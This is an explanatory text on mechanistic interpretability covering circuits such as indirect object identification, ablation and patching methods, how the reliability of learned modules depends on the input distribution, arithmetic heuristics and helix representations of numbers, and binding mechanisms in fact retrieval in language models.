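# How reliable the learned components of large AI models are, and how their reliability depends on context

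## Learned modules and what it means for one to be reliable

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but they do not write the rules the network uses to make predictions. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and some parts of the network come to do identifiable jobs, such as copying a name from earlier in the text or adding two numbers. Such a part is called a module, whether it is a single unit or several acting together. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies these modules.

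Modules often work on some inputs and fail on others. Some are heuristics, which are simple learned rules that respond to a pattern in the input and favour certain outputs but are not a general method. Whether a heuristic gives the right result can depend on context, which means everything in the input except the values the module should work on, such as the wording, the length, the order of the facts, and the instruction at the top. How often a module does its job is a separate question from whether researchers have described it correctly, but the two are easy to confuse because the same experiments often provide evidence about both.

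### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test animal, the vector has 768 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. A component in layer 3 influences one in layer 9 by adding a vector that the later component takes as part of its input. In symbols, layer $i$ performs the update

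$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $a$ the contribution of the attention heads and $m$ that of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add up, so an experimenter can remove or replace one head's output without changing the outputs of the others in that layer.

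An MLP neuron works at a single position. It measures how well the stream $r$ matches a learned pattern $k$, passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and scales a fixed vector $v$ by the output. It then adds the scaled vector, $\sigma(r \cdot k)\,v$, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Many experiments measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one.

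A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of these vectors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field still lacks a satisfactory formal definition. One popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that expresses the model's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task.

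### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit is the one GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI), described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads supply the duplicate signal by a second route, Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the correct name, and Backup Name Mover Heads take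 over the copying when the regular Name Mover Heads are missing. On 100,000 generated sentences, the full model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

### Intervening on components

Ablation means replacing a component's activity with something uninformative to see how the model's output changes. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is arbitrary because later components may depend on the usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues therefore used average activity over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserved the sentence structure while removing the information about which name repeats. To their surprise, ablating all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The backup heads had compensated, so the small effect did not mean that the Name Mover Heads had been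 inactive.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on a second input, rather than with an average. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe three runs of the model. The first uses the original prompt, the second uses a prompt altered to remove the relevant signal, and the third takes a single component's activity from the other run while everything downstream proceeds as normal. For example, one could run the sentence about Mary and John with one head's output taken from a sentence about three other people. If the logit difference drops sharply, that head carried something the task needs. Wang and colleagues found the Name Mover Heads with a refinement of this method that swaps activity only along chosen paths through the network.

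An interchange intervention is the same operation, except that the experimenter picks a second input that differs in exactly one hypothesised variable and predicts beforehand how the output should change. For example, the heads that detect the repeated name might pass on which name was repeated or where it first appeared. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that differed in the position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they had seen when patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. This suggests that the heads mostly transmit the name's position and very little about which name it was.

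*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. Ablating a component can show that it affects the model's behaviour without showing what operation it performs. If we don't know the operation, we have nothing to check the component's output against, so we can't say whether it succeeded.

### A definition of reliability

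Engineers have long defined an item's reliability relative to a setting. The standard definition for software, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts, is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment. The US standards agency NIST cites a definition that also ends with "under given conditions". Engineers describe the environment precisely with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in use. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary deterministic programs. It defines a program's operational reliability as how often the output has a given yes-or-no property when the inputs follow a given distribution.

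The same construction fits a module inside a network:

$$R = P_{x \sim D}\big(\,d(m(x), f(x)) \le \delta\,\big)$$

Here $m(x)$ is what the module computes on input $x$, $f(x)$ is what it should compute, $d$ is a distance between the two, $D$ is a distribution of inputs with their contexts, and $\delta$ is the largest error we tolerate. For a detector that is either on or off, $\delta$ is zero. For a module that supplies a rough sum which later components refine, an error of 5 might be harmless.

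Whether a module counts as reliable depends on the choice of target function $f$. Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the IOI circuit to build difficult inputs. Between introducing John and Mary and saying that John hands something over, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names repeat. The share of sentences on which the model scored the subject above the indirect object rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, compared with 0.4% for a control version whose extra sentence repeated the subject. Wang and colleagues do not claim to fully understand what goes wrong in these sentences, but whether the duplicate-detecting heads failed depends on $f$ in any case. Marking "Mary" is correct if their job is to mark names that have occurred before, but a mistake if their job is to mark the giver.

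The distribution $D$ matters at least as much. Suppose a module finds the largest number in a list, and is right on 99% of short lists and 60% of long ones. On a mix of 90% short and 10% long lists its reliability is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.951$$

or 95.1%. On an even mix it is 79.5%. The module has not changed at all between the two calculations, and by choosing the mix one can obtain any figure from 60% to 99%. A reliability without a stated $D$ is therefore not a vague number but an undefined one. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) carries out this arithmetic for systems made of several language models: it divides the possible demands into subdomains, estimates a failure rate in each, and weights the rates by usage, treating the usage shares themselves as uncertain when the log of past demands is short.

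Estimating reliability from a sample also adds uncertainty. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats each demand as an independent trial with two outcomes, which gives a binomial confidence interval for the share of failures. If a module succeeds on 95 of 100 sampled inputs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 89% to 98%, and this interval applies only to inputs drawn from the same $D$.

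A serious objection to measuring reliability as a single average is that the mix of inputs may not be fixed. People can type anything into a language model, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that AI agents, which act on web pages and tools that no designer listed in advance, have no fixed distribution of demands over which to average a failure rate. One way to measure reliability without a single average is to report each kind of context separately, along with the lowest score. In the example of the lists, this worst-case reliability is 60% whatever the mix. A stricter test is whether any permitted input makes the module fail. Worst-case reliability is the safer guide when the mix is unknown or somebody may choose inputs to cause a failure, while average reliability suits a user who knows roughly what inputs will come and can tolerate some errors.

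A model's average accuracy can be very different from its accuracy on a particular kind of prompt. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, each about handing over one of eight objects, such as a drink, a book or the keys. Earlier work had treated these objects as interchangeable filler. Overall accuracy was 79.7%, but the model failed on 93.3% of the prompts with "the keys" and 7.5% of the rest. That one noun accounted for 42 of the 61 failures, which the average alone does not show. Across five random draws of the prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%. These figures describe the whole model, and they are not comparable with the 99.3% from Wang and colleagues, who checked only whether the model preferred the right name to the other name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the first word generated to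 be exactly the right name, so continuing "John gave the keys to" with "the" would count as an error.

### Four kinds of failure

A module that marks repeated names can go wrong in several ways. It can stay inactive when a name repeats (a miss) or become active when no name repeats (a false activation). It can become active when a name repeats but pass on the wrong position (a wrong value). It can also pass on the right position, but later components don't use it, outweigh it or use it incorrectly (an unused value). Misses, false activations and wrong values all lower $R$, provided that $D$ includes inputs on which the module should be inactive. An unused value lowers only the model's accuracy, not $R$.

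In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of unused values. They studied seven language models on a small coding task, closing one to four open parentheses, and measured which of the four possible tokens each attention head favoured. One head in CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, was right almost 100% of the time on all four versions of the task, while the complete model averaged 96%. Most of the accurate heads were accurate on only one version and added noise on the others. GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, scored 0% on three and four parentheses, but its accuracy rose to about 100% when Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of its ten most reliable heads by a constant. The model already had the right signal, but it was too weak to determine the answer. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts were synthetic, which may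 make the method look more effective than it is. Amplifying heads also helped far less on arithmetic, where the largest gain was about 20 percentage points.

Their measurements also give rough rates of misses and false activations. A component's recall for a given token is the share of inputs needing that token on which the component promotes it. Precision is the share of the component's promotions that are correct. Most components scored low on both, a few had high recall, and almost none had high precision. False activation is therefore normal for these components. A model can still be more reliable than nearly all of its modules, because most of its right answers come from many imprecise contributions that add up to put the correct token slightly ahead.

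Showing that a false activation causes errors requires an intervention. In the IOI prompts about keys, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a sparse-autoencoder feature that an automatic labelling tool had described as referring to cryptographic keys. The feature was almost inactive unless the sentence mentioned ordinary keys, and it was about 56 times more active on failed prompts than on successful ones. Removing the feature's contribution lowered accuracy on those prompts slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%, so its misfiring on the other sense of "key" does not explain the errors by itself. The cause may lie in an earlier layer or in several features together.

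### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a common form of the score:

$$F(C) = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(M)$ is the full model's average score on the task, $s(C)$ is the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and $s(\varnothing)$, the empty baseline, is the score when every component under study is ablated. The score is usually a logit difference, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". If the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the empty baseline 0.5, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues left out the baseline and found that the IOI circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference.

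The faithfulness formula always compares a circuit with the model, and the correct answer enters only through the choice of score. A circuit can therefore be a faithful description of an unreliable mechanism. GPT-2 XL never closed three parentheses correctly in the tests by Rai and colleagues, so a circuit that reproduced all its logits there would have a faithfulness of 1 and would never close them correctly either. Rai and colleagues also found that the near-perfect head in CodeLlama attends mainly to the first function name in the prompt. If a researcher wrongly guessed that it works by attending to the parentheses that are still open, the head would be just as reliable.

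Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether the feature or its label is wrong. The feature with the cryptographic label may be a detector of encryption terms that misfires on house keys, or a mislabeled detector of the word "keys" that works perfectly. Telling which requires an independent reason for assigning it one job or the other.

Faithfulness scores need careful interpretation, even as measures of description. They can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit whose logit difference was far larger than the full model's. Scores also depend on how the experimenter ablates the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to remove components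 or the connections between them. Averages can also hide errors that cancel. If the model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two inputs and the circuit has 5 on one and 1 on the other, their averages are equal even though the circuit matches the model on neither input.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) distinguishes faithfulness from completeness. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing the two. A reduced circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, but it diverged from the model much sooner under these removals. The full circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but by searching deliberately they found sets whose removal opened a gap of 3.09 between circuit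 and model, 87% of the original logit difference.

### How far the word "module" is justified

Engineers build machines from parts with known boundaries, but training doesn't guarantee that a network will have such parts. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. Single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which works because few features are active at once. Some representations also appear to spread over several layers. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for better units, but these reconstruct the model's activity imperfectly, and the features they find depend on the autoencoder's training data.

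The choice of unit can also change the result. Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were far less specific to their tasks than circuits made of neurons. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis to test against evidence from neighbouring levels, and it seems right to treat modules the same way. There are fairly good grounds for calling the IOI heads a module, because researchers can state what the heads do, intervene on it and predict the result. But this claim covers only a range of inputs, and the same heads may do other work elsewhere.

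Induction heads can serve more than one function. Researchers first identified them as heads that continue a repeated sequence: after "A B" and a later "A", they raise the score of "B". In the IOI circuit, the same kind of head supplies the position of an earlier name. A head that does both has two target functions, and a reliability measured for one does not apply to the other.

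## Arithmetic neurons that work on some numbers and not others

Arithmetic is convenient for studying reliability because people agree on the correct answers, such as 158 for "226 - 68 =", whatever they believe about the components that produce them. In the best-known account of those components, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models memorise answers or learn a general method, like the column subtraction that children learn. They concluded that the models instead combine many small rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

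The researchers mainly studied Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Each prompt contained only two numbers from 0 to 300, an operator and an equals sign. Llama3-8B answered 97% of the additions correctly, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. Its vocabulary has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce the answer in one step and can't work from right to left, carrying digits.

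### One subtraction, step by step

Nikankin and colleagues located the relevant components with activation patching. As the model processed "226 - 68 =", they replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer, 158, fell and how much the probability of the other prompt's answer, 38, rose.

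The first MLP layer processes each number separately and adds information about it to the residual stream. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy this information to the last position, the equals sign, where the model makes its prediction. Three heads do this for every operator, with one attending to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads in total, while multiplication needs 20.

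MLP neurons in the second half of the network then work out the answer at the last position. Nikankin and colleagues checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity off the model's activity. The probes could extract the answer with high accuracy only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. When they kept the important heads and all the MLPs and replaced everything else with its average activity, the resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. In the later layers, keeping about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, was enough. Both results come from prompts that the model answers correctly, so they don't show how it fails.

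One of these neurons, in layer 24, becomes active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and the vector it writes to the stream raises the logits of the tokens in that range, including 157 and 171 as well as 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic responds to a property of only one of the two numbers, such as whether the first number is even, and it often supplies information to later neurons without favouring particular answers. The model outputs 158 because many rules, none of which picks it out alone, each raise its logit a little and together put it ahead of its neighbours.

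### Matching neurons to rules

To find out how much of the circuit consists of such rules, Nikankin and colleagues examined the neurons' activity and defined types of candidate rule. A rule can concern a range of values, a remainder (such as numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5), a pattern of digits, or two identical numbers. For division, they added rules that favour a small set of unrelated results.

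They then tested every important neuron against every rule. If $k$ prompts satisfied a rule's condition, they took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron was strongest and measured how much the two sets overlapped. For direct heuristics, they measured strength as the neuron's activity multiplied by the logit that its vector gives to the right answer. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator implement at least one rule.

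The 60% threshold affects what we can conclude from the 91%. Since both lists have the same length, a neuron that only just passes leaves out 40% of the prompts its rule covers, and 40% of its strongest responses are to other prompts. As with the feature labelled for cryptographic keys, the mismatch may come from either the neuron or its label. Nikankin and colleagues give an example of an inexact label. Their candidate ranges are coarse, so a neuron that responds to second numbers from 105 to 205 is labelled "100 to 200". Judged by that label, it misses 100 to 104 and wrongly responds to 201 to 205, although its behaviour is regular.

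### Removing rules

Two ablation experiments tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect the model's answers. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one rule to zero and compared 100 prompts that satisfied the rule with 100 that did not. The model had answered all of them correctly before the ablation. On the prompts that satisfied the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on the other prompts. The second group serves as a control, because any general disturbance from zeroing neurons should affect both groups.

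After all the neurons for one rule were removed, the model still correctly answered about two thirds of the prompts that the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to every prompt their rule covers, so removing them doesn't affect the rest, and every prompt satisfies several other rules that still support the right answer.

In the second experiment, the researchers therefore used the prompt to choose which neurons to remove. For each sum, they used the numbers and the correct answer to list the rules that should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that did not apply. This is good evidence for the description, since the labels predicted which neurons would matter for a particular sum.

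### Why some answers are wrong

A model might get a sum wrong because too few of its neurons apply to it, or because the neurons that apply work badly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong prompts had more applicable neurons on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. To measure how much the neurons supported the right answer, they multiplied each neuron's activity by the logit that its vector assigns to that answer, then added up the results. Support was higher for the correctly answered prompts, but they call the difference only a "slight advantage" and plot it without stating its size in the text. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its neurons promote the right answer too weakly.

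That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The samples are small, and the measure combines two different faults. A neuron for even first numbers would lower the total if it failed to activate on "226 - 68 =", or if it activated but wrote a vector that barely favoured 158.

The measure also leaves out support for other answers. A model answers wrongly when another number gets a higher logit, so rules that raise the logit for 168 too much could cause an error without reducing support for the right answer, 158. This would also fit the finding that the model had more applicable neurons on prompts it got wrong. Testing this explanation would require comparing support for the right answer with support for the answer the model gave.

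### Rules in training and in a board game

Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that Pythia-6.9B began with one arithmetic method and later replaced it with another. They examined copies of the model saved during training, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The final set of rule neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that were also in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed. Removing the 25 most relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage. However, the finished model solves only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions on the test with numbers up to 300, so it may not be a good guide to how a more accurate model develops.

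A model trained on the board game Othello seems to have learned a similar collection of rules. In Othello, a player captures a line of opposing discs by enclosing it between two of their own. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examined an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves from the moves so far. It found evidence that the model computes the state of the board with many independent rules, each concerning a small part of the board, though it could not rule out that the model also contains one compact algorithm. One commenter suggested that such a collection may be close to optimal for this architecture, because applying a few general rules at many places isn't obviously more efficient than storing the full conditions for each square. Nikankin and colleagues think the Othello and arithmetic cases differ, because enough local rules could predict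 legal moves robustly, whereas no arithmetic heuristic is likely to cover all possible results.

### Numbers on a helix

Other researchers started from how models represent numbers, and describe what looks much more like a general method. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent numbers partly as waves, known as Fourier features. The MLP layers use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and the attention layers use fast waves to compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

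Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, worked out a geometry for this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. As a number $a$ increases, one part of its representation grows in a straight line while other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark model the residual stream as a fixed matrix multiplied by

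$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles, a method researchers call the Clock algorithm. Take 36 + 59. On a circle with period 10, each unit spans 36°, so the number 36 lies at 216° (the position of 6) and 59 lies at 324° (the position of 9). These angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On a circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

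To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity at the first number with the value their formula predicts. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activity and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The steps are similar to those in Llama3-8B. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, but they could not isolate this calculation in the model.

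A general representation doesn't guarantee reliable results either. GPT-J solved 80.5% of these additions but only 23% of those that Nikankin and colleagues set. The tests differed in that Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and added instructions to the prompt, which improved the results considerably. They also found an abrupt change in GPT-J's representation at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

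### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, computes 36 + 59. Their method, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute that imitates them, then traces how the substitute's features influence one another.

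Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 and for a sum near 92. The other handles the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. They compare such features to entries in a lookup table. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum for the combined answer to be right. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. A larger error in the estimate would produce an answer that is wrong by ten but has the correct last digit.

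The lookup feature also works outside ordinary sums. It was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding gives the year of publication. In one citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports similar reuse in Llama, which applies ordinary base-10 addition to cyclic concepts such as months. But finding a feature active in many settings doesn't show how often it is right in each. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as selected successes, and say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

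### Whether these accounts conflict

The helix and the rules largely describe the same neurons at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input of individual GPT-J neurons as a sum of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. If a neuron's input is a wave with period 10 that peaks at 8, and the neuron is active only near the peak, a plot of its activity will show a rule for answers that end in 8. A wave with period 2 likewise yields a rule for even numbers. Claude's lookup features would also count as rules, and its rough path resembles a set of range rules. Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier features but regard them as part of a larger mechanism.

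The match is incomplete. One of the subtraction neurons that Nikankin and colleagues list responds to multiples of 8, which none of the helix's four periods would produce directly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with their fitted waves, they recovered about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods operating together.

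Different models may also add in different ways, so a dispute over how language models add may have no general answer. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that when the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) affects which representation emerges. When the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a remainder after division by 1,000, which leads to circular representations.

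Researchers disagree more sharply about how organised the neurons are. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models do more than apply heuristics, because separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 (578) and replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512 (773). The output changed to 573. Across their test additions, such swaps produced exactly the intended number 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, these rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups were also large, together including about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of the smaller model, and the test sums involved no carrying, where digits depend on one another.

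Later work on the same family of models suggests that the digits are not fully independent. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) looked for directions in the residual stream that change one digit of the answer. A direction that changes the tens digit when the hundreds digit is 4 generally fails when the hundreds digit is different. It works again after a rotation estimated from the model's activity, but not after a random one. The model's representation of the tens digit therefore varies in a regular way with the hundreds digit. The rule neurons seem to depend less on the form of the question. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that equations, word problems and code share a core set of these neurons in three Llama-3 models.

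### Longer numbers and carries

Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models that split numbers into single digits. Such a model writes the leftmost digit of the answer first, before any of the digits whose columns might carry into it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models deal with this by looking only one digit ahead. This is usually enough for adding two numbers, but if the next column adds up to 9, whether it carries depends on the column after that, as in 147 + 255. With random digits, this happens in 10% of columns. With three numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 2, so totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 are ambiguous, and these make up 20% of cases.

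Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more gradual version of this idea. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model that handles one digit at a time, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer they defined a carry potential

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

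Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with random error and then rounds down, so the answer is off by one when the error pushes the estimate across a whole number. Assuming the error is normally distributed, they estimated its standard deviation $\sigma$ at about 0.05. Then a potential of 1.51 almost never leads to a mistake, one of 1.90 does about 2% of the time, and one of 1.98 about 34% of the time. The measured errors followed this pattern fairly well ($R^2 = 0.80$), with peaks near whole numbers and very few mistakes halfway between them. This explanation is also consistent with a short lookahead, because each further column contributes a tenth as much to $\Phi$, and beyond the second column the contribution is smaller than the typical error.

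This gives a much more specific account of failure than the comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong prompts in Llama3-8B, because it predicts from the digits alone which sums the model is likely to get wrong. But Wen and colleagues rely mainly on probes and maps of the final layer's activity, and they have not traced the calculation to particular neurons or heads. When they pushed that activity along a direction that runs from one carry to the next, the output digit changed. Cases near a whole number needed a smaller push, as the theory predicts.

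They also used the probes to correct mistakes. One probe estimated the sum of the current column and another the carry potential, and if no plausible carry could explain the model's digit, they replaced it. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a stricter variant with no margin for uncertain carries, supplying the true column sum brought accuracy to 90.5%, while supplying the true carry brought it to 96.0%. Most of the remaining errors in that variant came from the carry, and the model's column sums were mostly correct even where its written answer was wrong.

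## Retrieving linked facts from a text: three mechanisms and where each fails

When a language model looks up a fact in its prompt, the mechanisms it uses depend on where the fact appears and how many similar facts surround it. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" only if it has linked pie with Ann rather than Pete, which researchers call binding. The usual account was that models retrieve linked items by position. Since "pie" is in the second clause, the model would answer with the name in that clause. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that position alone doesn't explain retrieval from longer lists, where models also rely on two other mechanisms.

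### Three ways to find the answer

The positional mechanism works out the number of the clause that contains the queried word and fetches the answer from that clause. The lexical mechanism uses the queried word itself to find the item linked to it. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer, a signal that originates at the answer's token and leads back to it. In each case, a signal builds up at the last position of the prompt, and the model uses it to locate and copy the answer.

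The lexical mechanism works only if the answer's token carries some trace of the queried word. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" comes after "Tim", so it can take in information about Tim. Given the question "What does Tim love?", the model can find the token with a trace of "Tim" and copy "tea". The mechanism fails for "Who loves tea?" because attention can't draw on later tokens, so the token "Tim" can't carry any trace of "tea".

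The reflexive mechanism avoids this problem. The token "tea" stores a pointer to "Tim", the word "tea" in the question retrieves that pointer, and the last position uses it to find "Tim". This mechanism should be unavailable for "What does Tim love?", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and so cannot store a pointer to it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked for the extra step by blocking attention between chosen tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. When the answer came first in its clause, they blocked attention in layers 8 to 12 from the queried word to its earlier mention and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came second, they blocked attention from the queried word to all the listed items in every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. The lexical signal therefore seems to come from the question alone, while the reflexive signal has to come from the list.

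### One swap, three different answers

In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts for interchange interventions in which the mechanisms give different answers. In their example, the first prompt links Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The second links Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

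They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from the second prompt. They made the swap at the last layer before the model fetches the answer, so it transferred the signal for finding an answer. Ann is in the second clause of the second prompt, so a positional signal leads to the second clause of the first prompt, and the model answers "jam". A lexical signal carries "Ann", who loves ale in the first prompt, so the model answers "ale". A reflexive signal points to "pie", which also appears in the first prompt, so the model answers "pie". If the swap has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

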